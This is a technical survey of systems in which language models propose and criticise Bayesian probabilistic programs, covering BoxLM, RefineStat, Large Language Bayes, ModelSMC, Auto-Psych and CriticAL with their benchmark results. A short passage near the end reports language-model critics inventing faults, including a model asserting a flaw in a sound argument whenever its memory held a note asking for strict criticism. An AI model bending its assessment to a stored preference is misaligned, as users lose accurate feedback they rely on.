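The theorems guarantee only that the sampler approaches the posterior. Whether the posterior is near the truth depends on whether the language can express the process that produced the data. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) explains that if one candidate is true, its posterior probability approaches 1 as the data accumulate, but if none is true, the probability of the closest candidate approaches 1 instead. A posterior probability of 99.9% therefore doesn't show whether a candidate is true or only the closest of those considered.

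"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log score per observation that a model loses compared with the true process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a general version of the result in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. They show that the posterior concentrates near the closest distribution that the prior allows, which may still describe the data poorly.

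The posterior can also put almost all its probability on one candidate when no candidate is better than another. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) discusses two models of a coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%. Suppose the coin is fair, so that both models are equally wrong, and 100 flips give 55 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by four, and each tail divides them by four. With ten more heads than tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A fair coin produces an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, in more than a third of such experiments. More flips do not help, because the typical imbalance grows with the square root of the number of flips.

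Averaging over the posterior doesn't help here, because nearly all the weight is on one model and the forecast gives heads a probability of 80%. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best held-out log score. For the 55 heads, stacking would give the two models weights of 58% and 42% and predict heads with probability 55%. It works here because a mixture of the two wrong models happens to give the right answer, which will not be true of every language.

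The problem also occurs in published research. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience where one model received almost all the probability, although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

Box's warning about the posterior for a model's parameters therefore also applies to the posterior over programs. If someone used the time series language to model the help desk's hourly calls, every program would allow for 3.7 calls or minus two, and the posterior probabilities would still add up to 100%. Fixing this requires a wider language, and researchers have widened these languages one kind of data at a time. *Incremental Structure Discovery of Classification via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), for instance, extends the sequential method to outcomes with two categories. A language model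 that writes programs directly in Stan or PyMC does not need such extensions, but it does not come with a grammar whose prior probabilities anyone can write down.

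## How does a language model run the whole loop?

Li and colleagues replaced the grammar and its search rules with two prompts to a language model, one to propose models as PyMC programs and the other to criticize them. Their system, BoxLM, therefore doesn't need an expert to design a restricted model language. Its only prior over programs is the language model's tendency to write some programs more often than others.

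BoxLM used GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Newer language models have long overtaken it, so the scores below are out of date. The design and the problems that the experiments exposed have dated less.

### One round, step by step

In BoxLM's main experiment, each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer receives a description of the dataset, the names of its columns, the data as a table or a plot, three programs from the previous round and the critic's notes on earlier work. In the first round it has only the data and their description. It writes eight programs.
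2. PyMC fits each program with a sampler and simulates data from the fitted model.
3. The software gives each program a held-out log score, estimated by leaving out one observation at a time.
4. The three best programs of the round become the examples for the next one.
5. The critic receives the twelve best programs from all rounds so far, with information about how well they fit. It writes hypotheses about where the models and the data disagree, and a summary of which approaches have worked.

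Three rounds produce 24 programs. PyMC could fit and score 78% of the programs when the prompt included the data as text, and 70% when it included only plots.

The fourth step discards a good program from an early round if the latest round has produced three others, even if those are worse. Li and colleagues chose this rule because keeping the best programs ever found sometimes made every later proposal a descendant of one early program. A better kind of model can score badly in its first version, and it would never be revised if only the best programs were kept. The critic's longer memory compensates for the loss of good early programs.

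*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) reprints both prompts from a later release of the code. The proposer's prompt requires a plan before any code, and comments that link lines of the program to the critic's hypotheses. It sets the sampler to three chains, one fewer than Stan's guide recommends. It also rules out Gaussian processes because of a fault in their log probabilities, so the search was not completely open-ended.

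The critic's prompt supplies the programs, their scores and a plot of each model's predictive mean and variance against the data. The mean and variance are the only information the critic gets about a fitted model's predictions. For example, the negative binomial model of the help desk matches both the mean and the variance of the data. If fifteen of the fifty hours had no calls and the model predicted only five or six such hours, neither quantity would reveal the problem. The critic would have to detect it in the data unprompted. The prompt also includes the instruction "do not suggest collecting more data", although collecting more data was Box's own remedy when two readings of a dataset disagreed.

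Scores rose on average from one round to the next, though not in every run. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the criticism, but each new round also gives the proposer better examples and eight more attempts, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the criticism helped.

### Kernels for six time series

In the first experiment, GPT-4V proposed kernels in a restricted language much like the Automatic Statistician's, changing expressions by the same three rules. Software then fitted the kernel parameters, starting from five different periods to avoid settling on the wrong one. The basic version tried six kernels per run, in two rounds of three. A larger version had four more base kernels and tried 24.

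The table gives the mean absolute error on the held-out part of each series. For the language model and the Automatic Statistician's greedy search, this error is averaged over three runs. N-BEATS is a neural network for forecasting.

| Series | GPT-4V, 6 tries | GPT-4V, 24 tries | Greedy search | Spectral kernel | N-BEATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
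| Beer | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Heart | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Milk | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Wine | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Wool | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

With six tries, GPT-4V had a lower error than greedy search on three series, a higher error on two and the same error on one. Greedy search fits many more candidates, reaching dozens within its first few steps. For the air passengers series, the larger version found a periodic kernel multiplied by a linear one, which describes the growing yearly cycle that the Automatic Statistician had also found.

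Neither search produced especially accurate forecasts. The spectral kernel, which involves no search over structures, had the lowest error of the Gaussian process methods on four of the six series. The results with six tries also depended a lot on chance. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a variant of the critic that carries its notes forward and updates them each round, the six-try error rose to 0.34 on air passengers and 0.41 on beer, while the 24-try version had errors of 0.04 and 0.07.

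### Twelve comparisons with experts

The second experiment let the proposer write any PyMC program it liked, apart from the restrictions in the prompt. Li and colleagues took four small datasets from a public collection, each with a program by a human expert:

- Eight schools: the estimated effect of a coaching course on test scores at each of eight schools, with standard errors.
- Dugongs: the ages and lengths of 27 sea cows.
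- Surgical: deaths after heart surgery on babies at twelve hospitals.
- Peregrine: yearly counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003.

They ran each dataset in three versions. The first was the original. The second kept the description but replaced the observations with data simulated from the expert's model. The third used the simulated data with no description and with generic column names such as x₀ and y. The scores below are totals over all observations, and higher is better. The last column comes from the repeat with the modified critic.

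| Data | Expert | GPT-4V | GPT-4V, modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.2 |
| – simulated | −18.1 | −18.3 | −18.4 |
| – simulated, unlabelled | −18.1 | −16.4 | −18.9 |
| Dugongs | 22.5 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| – simulated | 50.0 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| – simulated, unlabelled | 50.0 | 55.2 | 26.7 |
| Surgical | −40.3 | −38.0 | −37.4 |
| – simulated | −39.8 | −38.4 | −38.5 |
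| – simulated, unlabelled | −39.8 | −63.7 | −58.7 |
| Peregrine | −142.2 | −173.1 | −164.7 |
| – simulated | −130.5 | −179.1 | −177.2 |
| – simulated, unlabelled | −130.5 | −136.4 | −127.3 |

In the main run, GPT-4V's programs matched or beat the expert's in nine of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were the unlabelled surgical data and both labelled versions of the peregrine data.

"Level" is a broad category here because Li and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if it exceeded four times its standard error. The unlabelled peregrine program therefore counts as level despite scoring six points lower. Any two sensible models are also unlikely to differ much on datasets of eight or twelve observations.

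The comparison also favours the language model because BoxLM chose its programs by the same leave-one-out score that the table reports, and the best of 24 candidates will tend to look somewhat better than it is. The proposer had also seen every observation before it wrote the priors. For the dugongs, it capped the animals' maximum length at 3 and cited the observed data in a code comment as the reason. Leaving out one dugong when scoring such a program does not remove that animal's influence on the prior. The effect is probably small for a prior this wide, but it could be larger for a tighter one.

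The dugongs also show how little a score may reveal about a discovery. The expert's curve was

length = α − βγ^age

and GPT-4V, given the labels, chose a formula that biologists use for animal growth, the von Bertalanffy curve:

length = L(1 − e^(−k(age − t₀)))

Multiplying out the second formula gives L − Le^(kt₀) × (e^(−k))^age. This is the expert's curve with α = L, β = Le^(kt₀) and γ = e^(−k). Any difference in score between two programs built on these curves must come from their priors, their noise assumptions, or errors in the estimated scores.

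All the reported programs passed the usual sampler diagnostics, with R-hat no higher than 1.01. These included the peregrine program that scored 31 points below the expert's, so here too the diagnostics did not detect a bad model.

### When labels help and when they mislead

Given the peregrine labels, GPT-4V chose logistic growth, the standard textbook model of a population that expands until it reaches the limit its surroundings can support:

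N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − P₀)/P₀) e^(−rt))

Here P₀ is the starting population, K is the limit and r is the growth rate. When r is positive, the curve rises towards K if it starts below K and falls towards K if it starts above. It cannot fall and then rise, but the falcon population did. Pesticides had caused the population to crash, and the counts begin before the recovery. Over 40 counts, the 31-point gap means GPT-4V's program gave a typical count less than half the probability that the expert's program did.

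When the simulated data had no labels, GPT-4V fitted a fourth-degree polynomial in x₀, which can bend as often as needed to fit the counts. Removing the labels reduced its gap to the expert from 49 points to six. With the modified critic, removing them turned a 47-point gap into a three-point lead. This comparison is possible only for the simulated data, because Li and colleagues never removed the labels from the real counts.

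The labels seem to have led the language model to associate animal populations in general with logistic growth, and three rounds of criticism did not correct this, although the data showed the initial decline. Domain knowledge itself was not at fault, since someone who knew the history of peregrines in Europe would have expected a crash and a recovery.

GPT-4V avoided the bias, even with the labels still in place, when the prompt showed the real data and the fit statistics only as plots. It scored −143.5, almost level with the expert. This may be because a dip is easier to see in a plot than in a column of numbers, but a single result isn't enough to establish that.

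The surgical data gave the opposite result. With labels, GPT-4V used a beta-binomial model, in which each hospital has its own death rate and the rates vary around a common average. Without labels, it treated the task as ordinary regression and fitted a quadratic curve. On the simulated data, this lowered its score by 25 points over twelve hospitals, and the unlabelled program gave a typical observation about a seventh of the probability that the expert's program did.

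Without labels, the model lacked the fact that y counts deaths among x₀ operations, which cannot be established from twelve pairs of numbers. The shape of the peregrine counts, by contrast, is visible in a plot. Labels therefore helped most when they described how the data arose, and did the most harm when they suggested a familiar curve that the data contradicted. An analyst could run the search with and without labels and compare the results, though this would take twice the computation.

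A held-out score would not settle that comparison for every purpose, because leaving out one year at a time mostly tests how well a model fills gaps and gives little information about forecasts. The fourth-degree polynomial describes 1964 to 2003 well, but it is a poor guide to the falcon population of 2020 because it eventually rises or falls without limit, while logistic growth at least levels off.

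### Had GPT-4V seen the answers?

All four datasets were public before OpenAI trained GPT-4V, so a good score might reflect what the model memorized in training. The peregrine counts, for instance, appeared in a 2011 textbook, according to *Peregrine falcon breeding population data*, Poisson Consulting's documentation for a software package that includes them.

The concern is realistic for language models of that generation. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 part of a well-known data file and asked for the next rows word for word. GPT-4 could reproduce the Iris and Wine datasets in full. They then asked it to predict outcomes after seeing twenty examples. Its predictions for Titanic passengers were right 96% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Its accuracy fell to 82% after they altered names, identifiers and a few irrelevant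 digits. The same changes made no significant difference on datasets that GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised.

Memorised rows matter less for BoxLM, because PyMC computes the fit and the language model only writes the program. A memorised program is the larger concern, since eight schools is a standard teaching example and its usual hierarchical model appears in many tutorials. Simulated observations guard against memorised rows but not against a memorised program. They may even give an advantage to a language model that recalls the expert's program, because that program generated the data.

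The unlabelled simulated data are therefore the strictest test. In the main run, GPT-4V matched or beat the expert on three of the four datasets. With the modified critic, it was close to or ahead of the expert on two, and far behind on the dugong and surgical data.

Even this version cannot separate memory from legitimate knowledge, because removing the labels stops the model from using either. Bordt and colleagues found that disguising the variable names and rescaling the numbers reduced accuracy on nearly every dataset, memorised or not. On a newly compiled set of income records, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%. GPT-4V may likewise have failed on the surgical data because it could no longer match them to a textbook exercise, or because it no longer had information about what the numbers counted.

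The peregrine result is some evidence that GPT-4V was not simply recalling a textbook model. Courses often fit polynomials to such data, and the course page *poisson glm* from Rushing Lab uses them to model falcon counts. But GPT-4V proposed a polynomial only when it could not tell that the data were about falcons.

### Correcting a predator–prey model

Scientists often start from an established model and try to improve it. The third experiment used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of prey, b, and predators, c, change over time:

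db/dt = αb − βbc

dc/dt = −γc + δbc

Prey multiply at rate α and die in encounters with predators. Predators die at rate γ and multiply by eating prey. Li and colleagues simulated data from a slightly different system, in which the last term, predator growth from eating prey, was δbc^0.95 instead of δbc. With this change, doubling the number of predators cuts each predator's gain from the same prey by about 3%. The population swings in the simulated data shrink over time, which the standard equations cannot reproduce.

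GPT-4V wrote twelve programs in each of four rounds, under three conditions. In the first, it started from the standard equations. In the second, it started from a hybrid that adds a small neural network to those equations. The third also started from the hybrid, but the prompt asked for a model that an ecologist could interpret. Such equations are difficult to fit with Bayesian methods, so the software used gradient descent to find a single best value for each parameter. This part of the work therefore had no posterior or posterior predictive checks.

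Averaged over three runs, errors on held-out data were lower in all three conditions than for the standard equations, a pure neural network version and another hybrid. Asking for interpretability changed what GPT-4V wrote. One program written without that request only rescaled the neural network's corrections, but when asked, GPT-4V used the network to adjust the time a predator spends handling each catch, a quantity ecologists already use.

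GPT-4V could improve predictions without finding the right mechanism. One program started from the standard equations and added a limit on the prey population, a cap on how fast predators can eat, and a penalty for crowding among predators. The penalty resembles the true change, since both limit predators when they are numerous. The other two additions correspond to nothing in the system that produced the data, though an ecologist would find both plausible.

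Li and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the critic's checks in advance and worked with one-dimensional data. Fixing the checks matters less when a dataset has only one input, because a single plot shows nearly everything and the critic can spot a problem that its summary statistics miss. With twenty inputs, the critic would depend much more on someone having chosen the right statistic. In *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark where AI agents also choose which experiments to run, adding a version of the system called Box's Apprentice did not reliably improve the agents' performance.

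## Which steps do newer systems leave to the language model?

In BoxLM, software fitted and scored the programs, and GPT-4V did nearly everything else. Systems from 2025 and 2026 use statistical algorithms for more of the loop, though for different parts of it. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) restricts what a small language model can write and checks whether software can fit the result reliably. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) has a language model write a thousand or more programs and averages their predictions. ModelSMC, from *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026), keeps a population of programs and revises it over several rounds. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent weights programs by Bayes' rule and prompts a language model for new ones when the existing ones predict badly. Auto-Psych, from *Automating the science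 of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), also runs new experiments on people.

| System | Proposer | Critic | Basis for weighing or selecting | Choice of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxLM | language model | language model | held-out log score | none |
| RefineStat | small language model, under code checks | sampler diagnostics | held-out log score | none |
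| Large Language Bayes | language model, without the data values | none | marginal likelihood | none |
| ModelSMC | language model | language model | estimated marginal likelihood | none |
| Model Discovery Agent | language model, with standard models to start from | size of the prediction error | BIC or marginal likelihood | by software |
| Auto-Psych | language model | language model, with statistical tests | held-out log score | by software |

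### Getting programs that run

Small language models often write probabilistic programs that crash. When Kanda and colleagues prompted open language models with at most 8 billion parameters, only 10 or 11% of the PyMC programs produced posterior samples. Their system, RefineStat, checks each statement as the language model writes it. The distribution must exist in PyMC, its parameters must have the right names (`sigma` rather than `sd` for a standard deviation) and legal values, and the program must define every variable before using it. If a statement fails, RefineStat discards it and has the language model write another. These checks raised the share of working programs to between 45 and 50%, while checking the grammar alone raised it to 21%.

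Once a program runs, RefineStat applies seven more checks, most of them sampler diagnostics such as R-hat and the number of divergences. If the program passes fewer than five, the language model rewrites the program's likelihood and, after repeated failures, its prior. RefineStat then returns the program with the highest held-out log score among those that passed at least five checks. None of the seven checks compares simulated data with the real data.

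The table compares RefineStat's scores, obtained with a 7-billion-parameter language model, with those of OpenAI's much larger o3, BoxLM, and an expert's programs. Higher scores are better.

| Data | Expert | RefineStat | BoxLM | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 |
| Dugongs | 22.4 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 |
| Peregrine | −112.6 | −114.3 | −173.1 | −133.3 |
| Surgical | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −38.7 |

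Li and colleagues gave the expert's peregrine program a score of −142.2, not −112.6, so the two papers may have scored the data differently. The apparent large improvement on BoxLM is therefore uncertain.

The programs for the dugong dataset passed all seven checks but gave a typical animal only about 60% of the probability density that the expert's program did. On the eight schools dataset, the programs matched the expert's score, but their fits averaged 102 divergences. They still qualified because a program may fail two of the seven checks, a much looser standard than Stan's guide sets for final results.

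### Weighing programs by likelihood

Domke's method starts from a description of the problem in ordinary language, the names and types of the data, and the quantity z that the user wants to know. The language model writes many Stan programs from this text, t, without seeing the data values, x. Software fits each program m and combines the answers:

p(z | x, t) ≈ Σ wₙ p(z | x, mₙ), where wₙ = p(x | mₙ) / Σ p(x | mⱼ)

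This approximates the same kind of posterior over programs that Saad and colleagues computed for grammars, with the language model supplying the prior. The weights don't include the prior because programs the language model is more likely to write already appear more often in the sample. This avoids having to compute the probability that the language model writes a given program, which is difficult. Withholding the data values also prevents the language model from fitting its priors to them, as GPT-4V did with the dugongs.

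Domke invented new problems so that the language model could not recall the answers. In one, a user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and asks about the next day. It rained on eight days, including the last three. Many programs treated the days as independent and predicted rain with a probability near 8/22, or 36%. Averaging the predictions of all the programs equally gave 57%. Weighting them by likelihood gave 79%, almost entirely because of one program in which the weather on one day depends on several earlier days. The 79% is sensible because the weather stayed the same from one day to the next 17 of 21 times in the printed data (Domke's text gives 14).

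Weighting also gave clearly better results than a plain average on a problem about the density of gold along a rod, at least with 150 measurements. It had no obvious advantage on problems about opinion polls and city temperatures. Domke judged these results from plots of the predictions, so there are no held-out scores to measure any gain.

In the rain and polling problems, and in the gold problem with 150 measurements, one program received nearly all the weight, so the answer depends on whether the language model wrote that program. If it writes the best kind of program once in a thousand attempts, a run of 1,024 attempts, Domke's usual number, would miss it 36% of the time. The gold problem was harder because its description left out the data types. Only 71 of 16,384 programs could be fitted to the 150 measurements.

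Stan's handling of truncated priors also distorts the weights. If a program restricts a normal prior to positive values, Stan does not rescale the density to make up for the half that is cut off, so each such prior halves the program's weight, even if the model is good.

### Evolving a population

ModelSMC uses sequential Monte Carlo, the method that Saad and colleagues applied to time series, but a language model now rewrites the programs. The programs are scientific simulators, sometimes hundreds of lines long. Each round goes as follows:

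1. The software redraws the population if the weights have become too uneven.
2. It copies some programs unchanged. The language model rewrites the others, using their earlier versions and the feedback on them.
3. The software runs each new simulator many times and uses a pretrained neural network to estimate how probable the real data are under it, averaged over the prior for its parameters. This estimate becomes the program's weight.
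4. The language model writes feedback for the next round.

Wahl and colleagues prove a consistency theorem for an idealised version. As the number of programs in the population grows, the weighted average of any bounded quantity approaches its average under the posterior, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The theorem has four assumptions:

- **Coverage.** The language model has some chance of writing any program with positive posterior probability. Nobody can verify this. If it is false, the population converges to the posterior over only those programs that the language model can reach.
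- **Bounded weights.** No program can have an arbitrarily large weight. This is also hard to verify, though finite likelihood estimates make it more plausible.
- **Independence.** After the redraw, the language model rewrites each program independently. The practical algorithm does not fully satisfy this, because each rewrite also depends on the program's history and feedback.
- **Exact likelihoods.** The practical algorithm breaks this assumption outright, since it estimates the likelihoods from simulations.

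The practical algorithm also uses the wrong weights. The language model has read feedback about how earlier programs fit the data, so it writes well-fitting programs more often than the prior would. The correct weight allows for this:

w = p(x | m) × p(m | earlier programs) / q(m | earlier programs, feedback)

Here q is the probability that the language model writes program m after reading the feedback. Wahl and colleagues leave out the fraction because they cannot compute q. The data then count twice, once in which programs the language model writes and again in the programs' weights. For example, if feedback makes the language model write one kind of program four times as often as before, the odds in favour of that kind come out four times too high.

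In a test without a language model, where the true model was one of 20 fixed candidates, it grew to make up as much as about 80% of the population. The tests with a language model give less support for keeping a population. Wahl and colleagues compared ModelSMC with a version that repeatedly rewrites a single program, and with FunSearch+, an evolutionary search that also uses a language model. The table gives the median negative log likelihood of the best program over ten runs (lower is better).

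| Task | ModelSMC | Single program | FunSearch+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −45,835 | −57,028 | −48,794 |
| Neuron | 256.0 | 243.3 | 254.6 |
| Kidney | 42.9 | 36.5 | not applicable |

Rewriting a single program did best on all three tasks. On the neuron task, Wahl and colleagues also varied the population size while holding the expected number of new programs at 150. A population of 5 scored 248 and one of 150 scored 267, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The theorem's guarantee depends on large populations, but these results provide no evidence that large populations help in practice.

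A population lets scientists compare families of explanations. Across ten runs of the neuron task, ModelSMC produced 1,445 programs that added ion channels to a standard model. Additions involving a particular slow potassium current ranked first in nine of the runs. This is useful evidence about which mechanism to study next, but because the correction is missing, it is safer to treat the weights as a ranking than as probabilities.

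### Asking for new ideas after a failure

The Model Discovery Agent keeps a pool of candidate programs and uses the language model only to add to it. After each experiment, software refits the programs, weights them by Bayes' rule, and checks the leading program's median relative prediction error. If that median is above a threshold, the language model receives the data, usually with details of how the current programs fail, and proposes new programs. Because the check uses a median, one very informative failure may not trigger it immediately.

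Software also chooses the next experiment. Ideally it would pick the one with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the one whose result should most reduce uncertainty about which program is right. This is slow to compute, so Murphy uses the programs' disagreement instead:

score = Σ p(m) (prediction of m − average prediction)² / σ²

Here p(m) is the weight of program m and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. Suppose two programs are equally probable and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An experiment scores 4 if the programs predict 2 and 6, and 0.01 if they predict 3.0 and 3.2.

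Murphy tested the agent on three simulated systems. For each system, the baselines included a language model that predicted the outcomes directly from the data, without writing a program. One version of this baseline used the same experiments as the agent, so the choice of experiments cannot fully explain the agent's advantage over it.

In the enzyme kinetics test, the agent had to find the formula for a reaction's speed from 3 initial experiments and 22 that it chose itself. Nine of the 57 formulas are standard mechanisms, and the other 48 combine several. The agent's pool of candidate formulas started with nine standard mechanisms and up to 12 proposals from the language model, so it probably included the simplest of the correct formulas from the start. The main baseline, LLM-AutoSciLab, combines a language model with an evolutionary search for equations. In the 115 of 171 runs where the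 baseline could be scored throughout, the agent generally needed far fewer experiments than the baseline to reach a given error.

Results varied by formula. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass. For an enzyme with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the agent's error after 15 experiments was 0.033 and the baseline's was 0.750. For a reaction whose speed is a power of the concentration, the agent chose a curve that levels off and failed with an error of 0.115, while the baseline passed with 0.018.

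The agent used six experiments on each of 30 virtual diabetes patients to predict how their blood sugar would respond to new combinations of meals and insulin. Its predictions had lower errors than the language model's direct forecasts, a standard autoregressive model and a method that fits sparse equations.

The agent observed noisy voltages from six simulated neurons, whose ion channels open and close partly at random. Murphy compared programs that included this randomness with deterministic ones, using the same experiments and proposed mechanisms for both. On one neuron, the normalised error over 24 new tests was 0.38 with randomness and 7.41 without it. Across all six neurons, both versions did better than the direct forecasts.

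These comparisons test the whole agent. They are good evidence for combining explicit programs with numerical fitting, but they do not isolate the effect of the rule for when to call the language model.

### New experiments on people

Box's remedy for an ambiguous dataset was to run another experiment. Prystawski and colleagues automated this for three tasks from cognitive psychology. They started each task with programs based on published theories, then had Auto-Psych do three runs of three rounds. In each round:

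1. Software chooses the stimuli with the greatest expected information gain.
2. A language model writes an online experiment from a template, and the system recruits participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific.
3. The critic, another language model, proposes eight test statistics and compares the responses with data simulated from the best program.
4. The proposer receives any difference with a p-value below 0.05 and writes six new programs. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to five times.
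5. Up to eight of the programs with the best held-out log scores go into the next round.

In the first task, 359 people made 23,104 choices about which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. Each of the three runs produced a program that scored better than the four published theories. The best program has 17 parameters for the group and six more for each participant, while none of the four theories has more than seven in total.

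In the second task, participants saw several pictures and one word, such as "glasses", and guessed which picture the speaker meant. After nine experiments with 1,659 people, Prystawski and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested the winning program from each run on new choices by 1,108 participants. Two of the three winning programs predicted these choices significantly better than the best starting program, but the third did not (p = 0.37). This is the strongest test of any system in this group, because the data were collected after the language model wrote the programs.

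For the third task, which asks people to generalise from a few example numbers, Auto-Psych selected parts of an existing set of 272,700 responses instead of running new experiments. It again found a program that beat the published ones on the responses it had not selected.

The winning programs contained some unnecessary mechanisms. Prystawski and colleagues could remove five from the best language program with almost no loss of predictive accuracy, including one for whether a picture was in colour, since every picture was. Removing more soon made the predictions worse, so much of the added complexity was useful. Good predictions don't show that such a program explains how people think, and Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that it may not satisfy psychologists.

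Choosing experiments by information gain is not always best. Prystawski and colleagues cite simulations in which randomly chosen experiments led to better estimates, but Murphy found some evidence for the opposite in the chemistry benchmark.

### When no proposed program is right

As with the grammars, likelihood weights can concentrate on one program even when every program is wrong. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different weighting rule would help. They had a language model write 250 programs for each of three hazards (hurricanes, floods and wildfires) to predict the yearly losses of US counties. They fitted the programs to 20 counties per hazard and tested them on ten others. Domke's rule gave one program at least 99.8% of the weight every time.

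Stacking, which chooses the weights for their predictive score, spread them over two or three programs. The predictions hardly changed.

| Hazard | Largest weight, Domke's rule | Largest weight, stacking | Held-out score, Domke's rule | Held-out score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

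For floods, stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program without changing the score to three decimal places. The two programs must therefore have made nearly identical predictions, and those predictions were very poor. Even if the score of −370 is the total for all ten counties, it averages −37 per county, whereas a forecast that spread its probability evenly between zero and a trillion dollars would have scored about −14. Sharing the weight among programs that are wrong in the same way does not make the forecast appropriately uncertain, although Bhide and colleagues describe stacking as a better representation of uncertainty.

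Murphy's predictive check avoids part of this problem because it compares the leading program with the data instead of with its rivals. In one chemistry run, the check triggered new proposals after 6 and 15 experiments, and the second batch contained a formula that sharply reduced the error. Auto-Psych also recovered theories that were missing from its starting set. Prystawski and colleagues simulated responses from deliberately strange theories, such as one in which a sequence seems more random the more heads it has. The system recovered these more accurately than the published theories they had also left out of the starting set.

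A wrong program can still be good enough for a particular use. Each of Murphy's virtual patients had 13 hidden variables and the agent's programs could have at most six, so no program could be exactly right. The programs still predicted blood sugar better than the baselines did. But Murphy's agent assigns no probability to explanations that nobody has proposed, so its stated confidence in a program can be far too high even when its forecasts are useful.

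Weighing programs cannot correct a fault they all share, and every deterministic program in the neuron benchmark had the same fault. The large improvement came from allowing randomness in the ion channels, which was Murphy's decision and did not come from the language model or the predictive check.

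## How can a critic's complaints be tied to the data?

If every candidate program has the same fault, finding it requires comparing the programs with the data, because comparing them with each other can't reveal it. BoxLM used a language model for this. The model received the programs and a few summaries of their fit, and wrote down what seemed to be wrong. The system didn't check whether these complaints were true.

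### Invented faults

In *CriticAL*, BoxLM's designers (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) later tested how such a critic can go wrong. They simulated measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The radon level depended on the local uranium level and on the floor where it was measured (basement or first floor). The table also had two decoy columns, county and soil, which had no effect. The model under criticism used only uranium, so the right complaint was that it ignored the floor.

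The first critic was a language model that received the program, the data, and the mean and variance of the program's predictions, much as BoxLM's critic did. It recommended expanding the program in general ways. A second language model revised the program in response to each critique and often added every available column, including the decoys.

Newer language models rarely invent faults when not asked for criticism. *RPCBench* (2026) measures whether models object, unprompted, to faulty requests for recommendations. Eleven models wrongly criticised 24 of 4,400 valid requests, but they also missed about half of the faulty ones. A critic, however, is prompted to find faults, and a request for harshness can change its answer. In one example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 asserted no flaw in a sound business argument in any of ten attempts. When its memory held a note from a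 user's earlier request for strict criticism, it asserted a flaw with all ten versions of the note. It also called one step in the argument a straw man, though it had otherwise praised that step.

### From a complaint to a test

CriticAL has the language model write a test instead of a verdict. It works as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) receives the program, a description of the dataset and the meaning of each column. It receives neither the data nor the model's predictions.
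2. It writes a set of test statistics, usually 24, as Python functions. Each function takes a table and returns one number.
3. Software uses each function as the statistic in a posterior predictive check. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data.
4. Software multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics, a precaution called the Bonferroni correction. Without it, a critic that tried enough statistics would nearly always find one that looked unusual by chance. With 24 statistics and a threshold of 0.05, a single uncorrected p-value has to be below about 0.002 to count.
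5. The language model turns the function and its p-value into a written criticism for whoever revises the program.

The language model only chooses what to measure, so a mistaken suspicion does little harm. If the suspected discrepancy does not exist, the value from the real data will usually fall among the simulated values, and the software will drop the complaint. Withholding the data also prevents the language model from choosing a statistic just because the data happen to look odd by that measure, although it may remember some public datasets from training.

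Many of the functions compare subgroups. This one, slightly condensed, is for a real radon dataset:

```
def test_statistic(df):
    basement = df.loc[df["floor_measure"] == 0, "y_rep"]
    first = df.loc[df["floor_measure"] == 1, "y_rep"]
    return np.std(basement) - np.std(first)
```

Suppose that 200 basement readings and 200 first-floor readings have equal means but standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.6. If a model assumes the same spread on both floors, its fitted standard deviation will be about 0.82. Its simulated datasets will match the overall spread of the real data, so a check of the overall variance would pass. A check of the difference between the floors' standard deviations would fail, because that difference is 0.4 in the real data, while in simulated datasets it centres on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. This failure also suggests the repair, which is to give each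 floor its own spread.

For a model of population growth, the language model wrote a function that counts the steps in which the population rises. A count like this might have exposed BoxLM's worst mistake with the peregrine falcons, which was fitting a curve that could not fall and then rise.

The published formula for the p-value counts only one tail, so a critic that looks only for small p-values can miss a fault. If the basement readings varied much less than the first-floor ones, the difference would be strongly negative, nearly every simulated dataset would have a larger one, and the p-value would be close to 1. Counting both tails would fix this.

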